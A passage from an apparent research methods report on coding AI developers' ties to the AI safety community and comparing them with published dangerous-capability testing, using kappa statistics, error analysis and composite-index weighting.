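At the end of 2024, the statement and the Forum agreed on seven of the ten developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had both ties, while Mistral, DeepSeek and Zhipu had neither, so pₒ is 0.7. Five of the ten had a signatory and six were Forum members. If the two ties were unrelated, a company would have both with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and neither with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Adding these gives a pₑ of 0.5, and therefore:

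κ = (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4

Agreement between the two indicators is 40 percent of the way from chance to perfect. In a sample of ten companies, even that could be luck. Assigning six Forum memberships at random would give one to at least four of the five companies with a signatory about 26 percent of the time.

The same calculation for the other pairs, and for December 2026, gives these results:

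| Pair of indicators | Date | Developers agreed on | Expected by chance | Kappa | Weakly tied on both, out of all weakly tied on either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and Forum | End of 2024 | 7 | 5 | 0.40 | 3 of 6 |
| Statement and US agreement | End of 2024 | 7 | 5 | 0.40 | 5 of 8 |
| Forum and US agreement | End of 2024 | 6 | 4.4 | 0.29 | 4 of 8 |
| Statement and Forum | December 2026 | 9 | 5 | 0.80 | 4 of 5 |
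| Statement and US agreement | December 2026 | 8 | 5 | 0.60 | 4 of 6 |
| Forum and US agreement | December 2026 | 7 | 5 | 0.40 | 3 of 6 |

Miscoding one company can change these figures a great deal. If a Mistral founder turned out to have signed the statement by the end of 2024, kappa for the statement and the Forum would fall from 0.40 to 0.17. If a coder decided that xAI's two signatories were not senior enough to count, kappa would rise to 0.62. The difference between 0.29 and 0.40 therefore means little, and any kappa published for this sample should come with the range that recoding one company could produce.

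At the end of 2024, the statement and Forum indicators agreed more often than expected by chance only because of the three companies outside the United States. They agreed on four of the seven American companies, fewer than the roughly 4.6 expected by chance (kappa = −0.24), so knowing that an American company had a signatory did not help predict whether it belonged to the Forum.

The staff codes are incomplete, but they match signatures on the statement better than they match Forum membership. Among the seven developers with a staff code at the end of 2024, staff ties agree with signatures for six (kappa 0.72) and with Forum membership for four (kappa 0.22). This supports treating the Forum as mainly a tie between companies, although four of the seven staff codes are little better than educated guesses.

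### Five developers that change class

**xAI** had one of the three completely coded ties at each date, so a count of ties would show no change, but it had lost its two signatories and gained a US testing agreement. The early tie ran through individuals, including founders who probably knew Dan Hendrycks, while the later one is a contract between a part of SpaceX and a government agency. If the safety community influences testing through personal contact, xAI became less exposed to that influence over those two years.

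**Meta** belonged to the Forum in 2024 but had no signatory among its leaders, the opposite of xAI. A company's policy staff can arrange a membership without its scientists changing their minds. Meta's signature code changed from weak to tied when it hired Dawn Song in June 2026. Nobody else in Meta's leadership is known to have signed, so the code would change back if Song left.

Meta's missing testing agreement is harder to interpret because the company was already testing its models when Stanciuc called it the last holdout in June. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, runs to more than 150 pages and covers pre-release tests for loss of control and hacking. A developer can therefore refuse or delay an agreement and still test its models. If Meta has since signed one without announcing it, kappa for the statement and the US agreements in December 2026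 would rise from 0.60 to 0.80.

**Amazon**'s only tie under the five indicators is its membership of the Forum, but the indicators miss at least one other link. In its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (February 2025), Amazon thanks METR for feedback during the drafting. METR would be on almost any list of alignment non-profits, and advice on the rules for testing is close to the kind of influence that researchers are looking for.

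It would be unfair to raise Amazon's rating on that evidence before searching the other nine developers' frameworks for similar acknowledgements. The feedback might also have been a single email. But the acknowledgement suggests that Amazon's ratings of "weak?" on staff and "weak" on signatures understate its contact with the community, and that "received advice from a listed organization" could be a useful sixth indicator.

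**Google** counted as weakly tied at the end of 2024 only under the indicators for US agreements and current financial ties. Google DeepMind signed with the US institute about 20 months after OpenAI and Anthropic, and nobody has explained the delay. A lack of contact with the safety community probably doesn't explain it, because Google had dozens of employees on the Center for AI Safety's list and had helped found the Forum.

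Google's signature code has become a little less certain since then. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) links to a Fortune story reporting that Demis Hassabis had stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. If only chief executives count, Google's code for December 2026 would depend on whether his successor had signed. The code should stay the same under the broader rule, because the Center for AI Safety also lists Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president of Google, as signatories. A coder should still confirm that at least one of them worked at Google in December.

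Two **Microsoft** executives signed the one-sentence statement, and the company pays a membership fee to the Forum. It has also had an agreement that lets a government test its models, but only since May 2026. A company can form all three of these ties without hiring anyone from an alignment organization. Microsoft's tie by staff is probably weak. Microsoft may be closer to the community than Amazon, but the evidence for this is mostly the two signatures from 2023.

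### The developers with no known ties

Mistral, DeepSeek and Zhipu are weakly tied on all three complete indicators at both dates, so they are the obvious group to compare with everyone else. The evidence doesn't show that they are weakly tied on every indicator, because nobody has searched their investors for effective-altruist money, the staff codes for DeepSeek and Zhipu are unknown, and Mistral's staff code has low confidence.

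The larger difficulty is that these are also the only three developers based outside the United States. If they turn out to test less than the others, the cause could be weak ties or some other difference between American companies and French or Chinese ones, such as laws, customers or government pressure. No calculation on these ten companies can separate the two explanations, because all seven American companies have at least one tie and none of the foreign companies has any.

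The indicators partly create this pattern. An American non-profit organized the statement, an American agency signs the agreements, and four American companies founded the Forum. A developer in Paris or Beijing needs an international connection to get any of these ties, while one in San Francisco may need only local contacts.

The three companies also have far fewer resources than Google, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, so they may have fewer people to spare for testing or conferences. Size can't fully explain their lack of ties, because xAI launched with about a dozen people and soon had two signatories. But small companies may also get fewer invitations. Nolan reported in August that smaller AI labs were unhappy about the White House's unpublished framework for testing models, and that critics feared Washington was quietly deciding who would get a head start.

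All three release models that anyone can download, which could make them more or less likely to test. A developer can't recall a model once people have copied it, so it has a strong reason to test first. But it may also decide that testing is pointless if users can remove any safeguard it adds. Comparing the three with Meta helps a little, because Meta had strong Forum ties and also released its Llama models for download. If Meta tested Llama for dangerous capabilities and the other three did not test their models, open release could not fully explain why they didn't.

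Including a large Chinese company would help separate the effect of a developer's size from the effect of its country. Alibaba Cloud is a good candidate because the Future of Life Institute already grades it. Adding it to the main sample now would break the rule about fixing the list in advance, but a researcher could code it as a separate check.

### Chinese ties that the indicators miss

Zhipu has more contact with the international debate about AI risk than its row in the table shows. It signed the Seoul commitments, and its founder and its chief executive have each signed a public appeal for limits on AI. None of the five indicators counts these signatures. An American company with the same record would probably be known for worrying about human extinction.

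The safety community has Chinese members too, at least on the middle definition. The Center for AI Safety's list includes Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute. Zhipu's founder, Jie Tang, also teaches at Tsinghua. Working at the same large university is very weak evidence of a tie, but a coder could look for stronger evidence, such as papers that staff at Zhipu or DeepSeek have written with these researchers, or the researchers' former students who now work at either company.

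DeepSeek has fewer visible links abroad, but it has made safety promises at home. In December 2024, within weeks of the first coding date, it was one of 17 Chinese companies that signed a set of AI safety commitments through the country's AI Industry Alliance. Zhipu appears to have been another. A researcher who looked only at English-language pledges would wrongly conclude that DeepSeek had made none.

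Counting the Chinese commitments as a sixth indicator would again sort companies by country, with DeepSeek and Zhipu tied and the other eight developers weakly tied. An industry alliance is also not the safety community, for the same reasons the Forum isn't.

Government institutes raise the same issue. France set up an AI evaluation body early in 2025, and China presented a network of research institutions as its counterpart that February. Mistral would more naturally share a model with the French body than with CAISI, but the coding sheet has columns only for the United States and Britain. A fairer indicator would record whether a developer has given any government's safety institute access before release. The coder would also need to note whether the company had a choice, because refusing a state-backed tester may be harder for a Chinese developer than putting off the Commerce Department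 was for Meta.

For now, Chinese developers' staff and community ties should be coded as "unknown" rather than "weak". Someone who reads Chinese could probably improve these two rows more with a few days of research on co-authors, former employers and domestic pledges than with further work on the American companies.

### December 2026

Five codes changed between the two dates in the three complete columns. Meta gained a signatory and xAI lost its two, while Google, Microsoft and xAI gained US agreements. The weakly tied groups became:

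| Indicator | Weakly tied, December 2026 | Change since the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 statement | xAI, Amazon, Mistral, DeepSeek, Zhipu | xAI replaces Meta |
| Frontier Model Forum | xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Zhipu | None |
| US testing agreement | Meta, Amazon, Mistral, DeepSeek, Zhipu | Google, Microsoft and xAI leave |

Kappa for the statement and the Forum rose from 0.40 to 0.80 entirely because of one hire at Meta and the departure of two founders from xAI. No company joined or left the Forum, and the rise required no new signatures at Meta or xAI. If signatures were counted under the employer printed on the list, kappa would still be 0.40. The moves are real changes inside the companies, but three people's job changes are weak evidence that the two indicators now measure the same thing.

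The new agreements are harder to classify because both the companies' behavior and the meaning of the indicator changed. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI each entered into such an agreement for the first time in May 2026. But by then the institute had a national-security focus, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as a sharp change in the government's approach.

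A coder can separate the two kinds of change by applying the 2024 meaning to the 2026 codes. An agreement was better evidence of closeness in 2024, because Paul Christiano then led the institute's safety work. If only agreements from that period count, the three new ones drop out and the column is the same as at the end of 2024, so those three changes depend on accepting the indicator's new meaning. The sentence that people signed in 2023 has not changed, so the changes for Meta and xAI on the statement don't depend on a new meaning.

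An indicator's meaning can also change while every code stays the same. Anthropic and OpenAI are coded "tied" for US agreements at both dates, although NIST renegotiated the terms in between. The Frontier Model Forum had the same six members at both dates, but they adopted their information-sharing agreement only in March 2025. Membership in 2026 is therefore better evidence of contact between companies than membership in 2024 was, but it is not obviously better evidence of contact with METR or Redwood.

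The five developers with a signatory at the end of 2024 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI) were the same five that had a US agreement in December 2026. A random choice of five companies would have a 1 in 252 chance of producing the same list. Perhaps companies whose leaders had called AI an extinction risk were more willing to let a government examine their models. But a comparison noticed after seeing the data deserves less trust than one chosen beforehand, and xAI's signatories had apparently left by the time it mattered most. An unannounced agreement with Meta or Amazon would also break the match.

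A moderate kappa proves little about ties to the safety community, as the White House accord of September 2026 shows. The safety community had no visible part in the accord, which five of the ten developers signed, including xAI but not Microsoft or Amazon. Yet the accord and the Forum classify seven of the ten developers the same way, with a kappa of 0.40, the same as the statement and the Forum had in 2024.

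Nationality is again the shared element, because Mistral, DeepSeek and Zhipu are outside both the accord and the Forum. Among the seven American companies, kappa for the two falls to −0.24. A researcher should therefore calculate kappa separately for the American companies before treating agreement as a sign of closeness to the community. The statement and the Forum still agree on six of the seven in December 2026, with a kappa of 0.59, but only if Song is counted as a Meta signatory and xAI has no signatory left.

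## Checking that the measure does not contain the outcome

Even if a coder records every tie correctly, the gap in testing between strongly and weakly tied developers can be misleading. Forming a tie may itself involve testing, testing may have led to the tie, or the tie may have formed too late to explain the tests. Coding errors are a separate problem, and random ones tend to make a real gap look smaller.

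### When a tie is partly a test

The US testing agreements overlap most clearly with the outcome, because a company that signs one has arranged for a government to test its models. The overlap grows if the coder's source for published tests credits the company for tests the government ran. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) did this by listing the British and American institutes' joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as evidence that Anthropic is open about safety tests.

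Membership in the Frontier Model Forum overlaps less with the outcome, because the Forum asks applicants for evaluation guidelines, not results. A company can have guidelines without doing much testing, and in its 2026 index the Future of Life Institute called commitments an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice. Members may not have needed a full safety framework in 2024. Meta had belonged to the Forum for almost seven months when the institute's 2024 index found that, of the six companies it graded, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published one.

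Overlap has already affected a published comparison. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no items, using what each had disclosed by the end of 2024. The six Forum members took the top six places and averaged 74.4 percent, against 40.7 percent for the other ten. But members earned points for sharing information with other companies and for belonging to a body that shares information on risks, largely because they were in the Forum. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned another point for their agreements with the US institute.

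The two Forum points are worth 6.7 percentage points of a company's score, so they can account for at most a fifth of the 34-percentage-point gap. Anyone using these scores to study the Forum's influence should still remove both points first.

A coder can check whether a tie overlaps with the outcome by asking whether a company that had never tested a model could have that tie. Such a company could have a signatory, a donor or former alignment staff, but it could not keep a testing agreement active for long, so that tie overlaps with the outcome.

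### Which came first

Testing can also create ties. A developer that decides to test for biological risks needs people who know how to do it, and it may hire them from alignment organizations or ask those organizations for advice.

Amazon's contact with METR seems to have grown this way. In *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), first released in 2024, Amazon mentioned that it had started a partnership with METR. By January 2026, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) had thanked METR for reviewing Amazon's tests of whether the model could automate research. That review depended on Amazon having tests to review. "Received advice from a listed organization" would therefore be a poor sixth indicator if the coder found the advice in test reports, because only companies that publish such reports could score on it.

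To check for reverse order, the coder looks for signs that a company was testing, or had promised to test, before the tie formed. Publication dates are not enough, because tests take months to design and run. Meta joined the Forum on 20 May 2024 and published *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that July. The paper reported uplift tests, which measure how much better people do at a harmful task with a model's help. In one, 62 Meta employees attempted a hacking challenge with only the internet, then a similar one with both the internet and Llama 3. In another, pairs of people spent six hours planning a chemical or biological attack, some with the model and some without. Meta could hardly have organized these tests in two months, so it had probably begun work on them before it joined.

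Earlier, in July 2023, Meta and the five other current Forum members had also signed voluntary commitments to the White House, which included testing for biological, chemical and cyber risks. The Forum may therefore have brought together companies that had already agreed to test. Inflection AI signed in the same month, never joined the Forum and scored only 37 percent in Wang and colleagues' assessment, which suggests that signing alone had little effect. But Inflection lost its chief executive to Microsoft in early 2024, so it is a weak test of either explanation.

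Ties formed after the testing they are meant to explain are easier to catch. The coder records the month of each tie and of the company's first published test, and does not use a tie to explain tests that came before it. OpenAI has used outside red-teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, since it launched DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). It published its report on this work for GPT-4 in March 2023, before the extinction statement, the Forum and the US agreement. Anthropic published test results for Claude 3 in March 2024, five months before it signed with the US institute.

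The same problem affects the December 2026 codes. Meta released its Muse Spark report on 8 April 2026, together with *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), an outline of its new testing rules. Meta is coded as "tied" on the 2023 statement because Dawn Song signed it, but she didn't join Meta until June, so her arrival can't have caused the April report, though it may affect the next one.

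The table applies the three checks to the codes for the end of 2024:

| Indicator | Could a company have the tie without testing? | Could testing lead to the tie? | Did the tie come before published tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Yes | Easily, through hiring | Unknown without hiring dates |
| Money | Yes | Unlikely for early grants and investments | Yes for Anthropic, the only current tie |
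| 2023 statement | Yes | Possibly, if testing worries a company's leaders | Yes for Anthropic and Google; no for OpenAI |
| US agreement | No | Easily, since a company with tests ready can sign sooner | No for both signers |
| Forum | Partly | Easily, since applicants must show how they assess safety | Yes for Anthropic and Google; no for OpenAI; only just for Meta |

The US agreement fails all three checks, so researchers should not use it to explain testing. The Forum is doubtful on all three. The money indicator has the clearest dates but too few codes, so the statement is the only complete indicator that does not obviously overlap with the outcome.

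### What random errors do to the gap

Some of the tie codes are surely wrong, and the size of the resulting error is easy to work out if the mistakes are unrelated to testing. Let p₁ be the true share of strongly tied companies that test, and p₀ the true share of weakly tied ones. Two more numbers describe the labels:

- PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of companies labelled "strong" that really are strongly tied.
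- NPV (negative predictive value) is the share of companies labelled "weak" that really are weakly tied.

The group labelled "strong" is a mixture. A share PPV of it tests at the rate p₁, and the rest, which belongs in the other group, tests at the rate p₀. The group labelled "weak" is a mixture in the same way, so the rates that a researcher observes are:

q₁ = PPV × p₁ + (1 − PPV) × p₀

q₀ = NPV × p₀ + (1 − NPV) × p₁

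Subtracting the second line from the first and collecting terms gives the observed gap:

q₁ − q₀ = (p₁ − p₀) × (PPV + NPV − 1)

Suppose 90 percent of strongly tied companies test and 40 percent of weakly tied ones do, a true gap of 50 points. If 80 percent of the "strong" labels and 70 percent of the "weak" labels are right, the observed rates are 80 percent for companies labeled strong and 55 percent for those labeled weak. The observed gap is 25 points, which is the true gap multiplied by 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5. If the two accuracies add up to 1, the labels carry no information and the expected gap is zero.

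Epidemiologists meet the same problem when they guess which workers breathed in a harmful substance. *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives* gives an example in which 20 percent of workers are exposed to a hazard that raises their risk of lung cancer by 50 percent. The method for identifying them correctly classifies 80 percent of exposed workers and 80 percent of unexposed workers. Because most workers are unexposed, only half of those labelled "exposed" really are. The apparent increase in risk falls to about 20 percent.

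In Wang and colleagues' study, two of the researchers separately coded 480 items from company documents and agreed on 363, or 76 percent, before the team discussed the rest. If their mistakes were independent and equally common, each was right about 86 percent of the time. If labels were that accurate in both groups, a true gap of 50 points would appear as only 36. Coding ties may be harder than coding disclosures, since nobody publishes a list of former alignment staff.

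### Errors that make the gap grow

The formula holds only if a company's chance of being mislabeled doesn't depend on whether it tests. *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* calls errors that meet this condition nondifferential, and errors that depend on the outcome differential.

Differential errors can create a gap where none exists. In a hypothetical sample of four strongly tied and four weakly tied companies, where two in each group test, the true gap in testing rates is zero. Companies that test publish long reports full of names, so the coder notices a trivial link at one weakly tied tester and labels the company "strong". The coder also misses the real ties of one strongly tied company that publishes nothing, and labels it "weak". Although six of the eight labels are still right, three of the four companies labelled "strong" now test, against one of the four labelled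 "weak", a gap of 50 percentage points.

Coding every "unknown" as "weak" risks building the outcome into the measure. A company that discloses little about its staff is also less likely to publish tests, so the weak group would fill with companies that publish nothing. The best protection is to have one person code the ties and another code the tests, without seeing each other's work, and to leave the unknowns out.

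Random errors don't always shrink a gap either. *Lung cancer and diesel exhaust*, a critique of studies on the subject, points out that chance can push a particular result upwards even when errors lower results on average. With ten companies, one error in that direction is enough to widen the gap.

### Who had published results by the end of 2024

For the comparison, a developer counts as having published if, by 31 December 2024, it had released results from at least one dangerous-capability test of its own model. This standard is easy to meet and ignores quality.

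| Developer | Published results? | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Biological, hacking and autonomy tests of Claude models | High |
| OpenAI | Yes | Tests in its report on o1 | High |
| Google | Yes | A paper on dangerous capabilities and the Gemini 1.5 report | High |
| Meta | Yes | Hacking, chemical and biological tests of Llama 3 | High |
| Amazon | No, borderline | Described outside tests but gave no results | Medium |
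| Zhipu | No, borderline | Reported some checks on cyber risks; no detailed results known | Low |
| Microsoft | None found | Phi-4 report covers misbehaviour and jailbreaks | Medium |
| xAI | None found | Published no risk assessments | High |
| Mistral | None found | No relevant report known | Low |
| DeepSeek | None found | No relevant report known | Low |

The four companies coded "yes" did quite different amounts of work. Google's paper had 29 pages on dangerous capabilities, plus 44 pages of appendices. Meta covered biological and hacking risks in about two pages of its Llama 3 paper. It also published *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), in which Llama 3 tried to carry out the stages of a ransomware attack on a test server by itself. The Future of Life Institute's 2024 index recorded no tests of model autonomy by Meta, while Anthropic and Google had run some.

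Amazon is the hardest company to code because its Nova report describes serious testing by outsiders but doesn't give the results. Deloitte asked the model 30 questions related to biological weapons, a group at Carnegie Mellon University tested it on 39 hazardous chemicals, and the firm Nemesys Insights had eight experts plan the theft and use of radioactive material. Wang and colleagues gave Amazon the point for reporting safety evaluations, but not the one for reporting the results of adversarial testing.

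*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) compares two Nova models on four sets of chemical and biological questions and on hacking challenges. Amazon published it in July 2025, fourteen months after joining the Forum. Membership may have encouraged publication, but Amazon also signed the Seoul commitments the day after it joined, so the timing is consistent with either cause.

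### Tests that nobody published

"None found" means that a company had no known published results, though it may still have tested. In the Future of Life Institute's survey for its 2024 index, xAI said that two firms, Surge and Scale, had helped test its model for dangerous capabilities before release, but it had published nothing about this. It also said that checks for early warning signs during training did not apply, because its models were "not frontier". Even with the firms' help, xAI probably tested less thoroughly than Anthropic.

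Someone signing as "Dan" wrote at least one of xAI's answers, and the index names Dan Hendrycks as the company's safety adviser. This makes it much more likely that he was still advising xAI in 2024. The only evidence of xAI's testing therefore probably came through its tie to the safety community. A company without such a tie but with the same unpublished tests might have ignored the survey, and a coder would then have recorded no testing.

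Zhipu also answered, reporting that experts had spent fewer than 200 hours helping it assess risks from cyberattacks and that it had not consulted experts on biological or chemical weapons. It also reported giving the Chinese government detailed information about all its safety evaluations before releasing a model. A developer can therefore report its safety tests to a regulator without publishing them, and a measure based on publication will miss those tests.

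Microsoft's silence is also ambiguous because the company may have thought its own smaller models did not need the same dangerous-capability tests as the OpenAI models it relied on heavily. Its *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes two weeks of red-teaming for risky behaviour, but no dangerous-capability results. OpenAI tested its own models, and the two companies had a joint safety board to approve the release of their most capable ones.

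### The gap under each indicator

The table compares tied and weakly tied developers at the end of 2024, with gaps in percentage points. The main gap counts only the four companies that had published results. The last two columns use looser rules. The first adds Amazon, and the second also adds Zhipu and xAI because they had reported some testing.

| Indicator | Tied and published | Weakly tied and published | Main gap | Gap with Amazon | Gap with Amazon, Zhipu and xAI |
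|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 statement | 3 of 5 (60%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Forum | 4 of 6 (67%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | 67 | 83 | 33 |
| US agreement | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 of 8 (25%) | 75 | 63 | 38 |
| Staff (7 companies) | 3 of 3 (100%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 75 | 50 | 50 |
| Money (5 companies) | 1 of 1 (100%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | 50 | 25 | 25 |

Tied companies published more often whichever indicator defines the tie, but the main gap ranges from 40 to 75 points, and from 20 to 83 with the looser rules. Recoding Amazon alone halves the gap for the statement, because Amazon is weakly tied on that indicator, and widens the gap for the Forum, because Amazon is a member.

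The US agreement is tied for the largest main gap, at 75 points, and is also the indicator that fails every check. Both signers had published results before they signed, so the gap can't measure whether signing led them to start publishing.

OpenAI was publishing before the Forum existed, and moving it to the untied group for that reason reduces the Forum's gap from 67 points to 40. The same change reduces the statement's gap from 40 points to 17. Both reductions depend on counting OpenAI's March 2023 report as a dangerous-capability test, which is generous if most of the red-teaming concerned ordinary misuse.

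The statement's gap also depends on country. Among the seven American developers, three of the five with a signatory had published results, as had one of the two without, so the gap is only 10 points. Most of the original 40-point gap came from Mistral, DeepSeek and Zhipu, which had neither signatories nor published results. Chance could also explain the 40-point gap. If the four companies that published were picked at random from the ten, at least three would be among the five with a signatory about 26 percent of the time.

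The staff gap holds up better, at 67 points among the American companies with a code, but it depends on low-confidence codes. Across all seven coded companies, the gap is 75 points. It would fall to 42 if Microsoft turned out to have a group of former alignment staff, and rise to 100 if Meta did. Counting the three companies without a usable code as weakly tied would raise the gap from 75 to 86, for the reason given above about unknowns.

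Reverse order, in which plans to test lead to the hiring, is also most plausible for the staff indicator, since companies hire testers in order to test. Comparing when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each first hired people from alignment organizations with when each began testing would do more to explain this gap than measuring its size more precisely.

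## Combining the indicators and reporting the result

The gap in testing between tied and weakly tied developers depends on which indicator is used. Combining the indicators into one score requires deciding how much each tie counts, and at the end of 2024 that decision alone determines whether xAI ranks above Meta.

Most advice on combining indicators comes from rankings of countries. The main guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Much of it applies to companies too, though ten companies are too few for some of its methods.

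### Five ways to combine ties

The right rule depends on how a researcher thinks ties work:

- Any tie is enough. This suits someone who thinks that a single channel, such as one well-placed signatory, can bring the community's ideas into a company.
- A developer needs every tie. This assumes that a signature has no effect unless the company has the other ties as well.
- Count the ties. This makes every tie worth the same.
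- Add up weighted ties. The researcher decides, for example, that a signature is worth twice as much as a membership.
- Calculate a statistical score. The weights come from patterns in the data, mainly from which ties tend to occur together.

Only three indicators have codes for all ten developers. At the end of 2024 they were:

| Developer | 2023 statement | Forum | US agreement | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
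| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Google, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Meta, Amazon | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| xAI | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| Mistral, DeepSeek, Zhipu | No | No | No | 0 |

Seven developers count as tied to the AI safety community if one of the three ties is enough. Four count if at least two are required (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft), and only Anthropic and OpenAI count if all three are required.

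Most of these rules belong to one mathematical family, the generalized mean, which da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index*, use to describe indices of wellbeing. With x for each indicator and w for its weight, the score is:

M = ((w₁x₁ᵖ + … + wₙxₙᵖ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ))^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary weighted average. If a tie is worth 1 and its absence 0, every other positive p ranks the developers in the same order as that average, because raising 1 or 0 to a positive power doesn't change it. As p grows without limit, the score of any developer with at least one tie approaches 1. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is zero if any tie is missing. For yes-or-no ties, the choice is therefore between requiring at least one tie, requiring all of them, and using a weighted sum.

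A weighted sum also lets one tie make up for another. The OECD handbook points out that the weights in such a sum are rates of exchange, though people usually think of them as degrees of importance. If a signature is worth 2 points, and Forum membership and a US agreement are worth 1 point each, a company with only a signatory scores as high as a company with only the other two ties. Anyone who finds that result unreasonable would need to change the weights or use a method other than adding.

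### Why the ties do not have to agree

Several ties together make up a company's closeness to the AI safety community, and a company can have some without others. A low correlation with the other indicators is therefore not enough reason to drop one, though questionnaire designers often drop questions on that basis. *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies* gives the example of measuring stress by asking about job loss, a death in the family and divorce. These events need not occur together, and someone who has lost a job but is still married has had a stressful year.

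Bollen and Bauldry add in *Three Cs in Measurement Models* that the parts of a composite may even be negatively correlated, so the modest kappa of 0.40 between signatures and Forum membership is no reason to drop either indicator. Kruasom (2026) also rejects internal consistency as a test of validity for indicators that form a concept, in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*.

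Adding two closely correlated indicators can count the same thing twice. In one index of how ready businesses were for the internet, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. The OECD handbook leaves open whether both should get full weight, because that depends on what the indicators mean as well as on their correlation. The same doubt applies to a score that adds Dan Hendrycks's advisory role at xAI to the signatures of xAI's founders.

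### How the weights order xAI and Meta

Let the weights for the signature, Forum membership and US agreement be w₁, w₂ and w₃. In December 2024 xAI had only a signature and Meta had only a membership, so their scores are:

xAI = w₁

Meta = w₂

xAI ranks above Meta exactly when a signature weighs more than a membership. With weights of 40, 30 and 30 percent, xAI leads by 10 points. Swapping the first two weights puts Meta ahead by the same amount. More accurate codes would not help, because both companies' codes on these two indicators could be perfectly right and the order would still depend on the weights.

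Equal weights produce a draw, but they are also a choice. Someone might group the ties into personal ones (the signature) and company ones (the membership and the agreement), and give each group half the weight. The signature then gets 50 percent and the membership 25, so xAI wins. The OECD handbook warns about this effect of grouping and calls weights value judgements, whichever method produces them.

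If experts set the weights, the result depends on their judgement. In the handbook's main example, an index of countries' technology, South Korea ranked fifth of 23 with equal weights but second when the weights came from experts comparing the indicators in pairs. For AI developers, another problem is that many of the people who know these ties best work for the companies or for the safety community.

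### Statistical weights from ten companies

Principal components analysis weights the indicators so that the developers' total scores differ as much as possible. Analysts usually first divide each indicator by its standard deviation, a measure of spread, to put them all on a common scale. For the three ties at the end of 2024, the method gives 31 percent of the weight to the signature, 30 percent to Forum membership and 39 percent to the US agreement. With these weights, xAI scores barely higher than Meta.

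If Amazon had an unannounced US agreement in 2024, the weights would become 28, 37 and 35 percent, and Meta would move well ahead of xAI, although nothing about either company would have changed. The original weights also favour the US agreement, which is partly a test. It outweighs the signature only because fewer developers had an agreement, which is a poor reason to think it matters more.

The OECD handbook advises against this kind of analysis when the sample is small compared with the number of indicators. It lists several rules of thumb for sample size, all of which it calls arbitrary. The most popular requires ten cases per indicator, which means 30 developers for three indicators and 50 for five. With three indicators, a sample of ten developers meets only the loosest rule, three cases per indicator. It would fail that rule too if the staff and money indicators were complete, because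 there would then be five indicators.

A larger sample would make the weights more stable, but it wouldn't make them right. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues include principal components in their review as a warning, because the method identifies "what varies most, not what matters most". Their worked example also shows that the choice of method changes countries' rankings significantly.

Item response models, which testing agencies use to score exams, have a different problem. They treat a tie like an exam question that a closer company is more likely to get right:

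P(tie) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the company's closeness, b is how hard the tie is to get, and a is how sharply the tie separates close companies from distant ones. As Bollen and Bauldry note, such models assume that one hidden trait produces all the answers, which is doubtful for ties. The model would also have to estimate 16 numbers, ten for the companies and six for the ties, from 30 yes-or-no entries.

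The usual estimates would fail for five of the ten companies. The best-fitting closeness is infinite for Anthropic and OpenAI, which have every tie, and minus infinity for Mistral, DeepSeek and Zhipu, which have none. The simplest version of the model, in which every tie has the same a, ranks companies exactly as the plain count does, so a researcher may as well use the count.

### Ranking companies without choosing weights

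Another option is to rank one developer above another only if it has every tie the other has and at least one more. *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2012) proves that a ranking holds under all possible weights exactly when the higher-ranked item scores at least as high on every indicator. If Google matches or beats Meta on every tie, no weights can put Meta ahead, but if Google fell short on even one, giving that tie all the weight would put Meta ahead.

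The ten developers form 45 pairs. In 37 of them one developer is clearly ahead, and in six the two have identical ties. The order depends on the weights only in the other two pairs, xAI with Meta and xAI with Amazon, so any disagreement about weights is about where xAI ranks.

That is an unusually clear ranking. When Foster and colleagues examined the Human Development Index, the United Nations' measure of health, education and living standards, about 70 percent of all pairs of countries kept their order whatever weights were used. Among the top ten countries, only four of 45 pairs did. The ranking of AI developers is clearer partly because yes-or-no codes are crude. Google and Microsoft get the same codes for these three ties, though Google employs far more signatories.

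This table shows the same thing for each developer by giving its full range of ranks. A developer's rank is one more than the number of developers with a higher score, so developers with equal scores share a rank.

| Developer | Equal weights | Any weights above zero | Zero weights allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Google, Microsoft | 3 | 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Meta, Amazon | 5 | 5 to 6 | 1 to 6 |
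| xAI | 5 | 5 to 7 | 1 to 7 |
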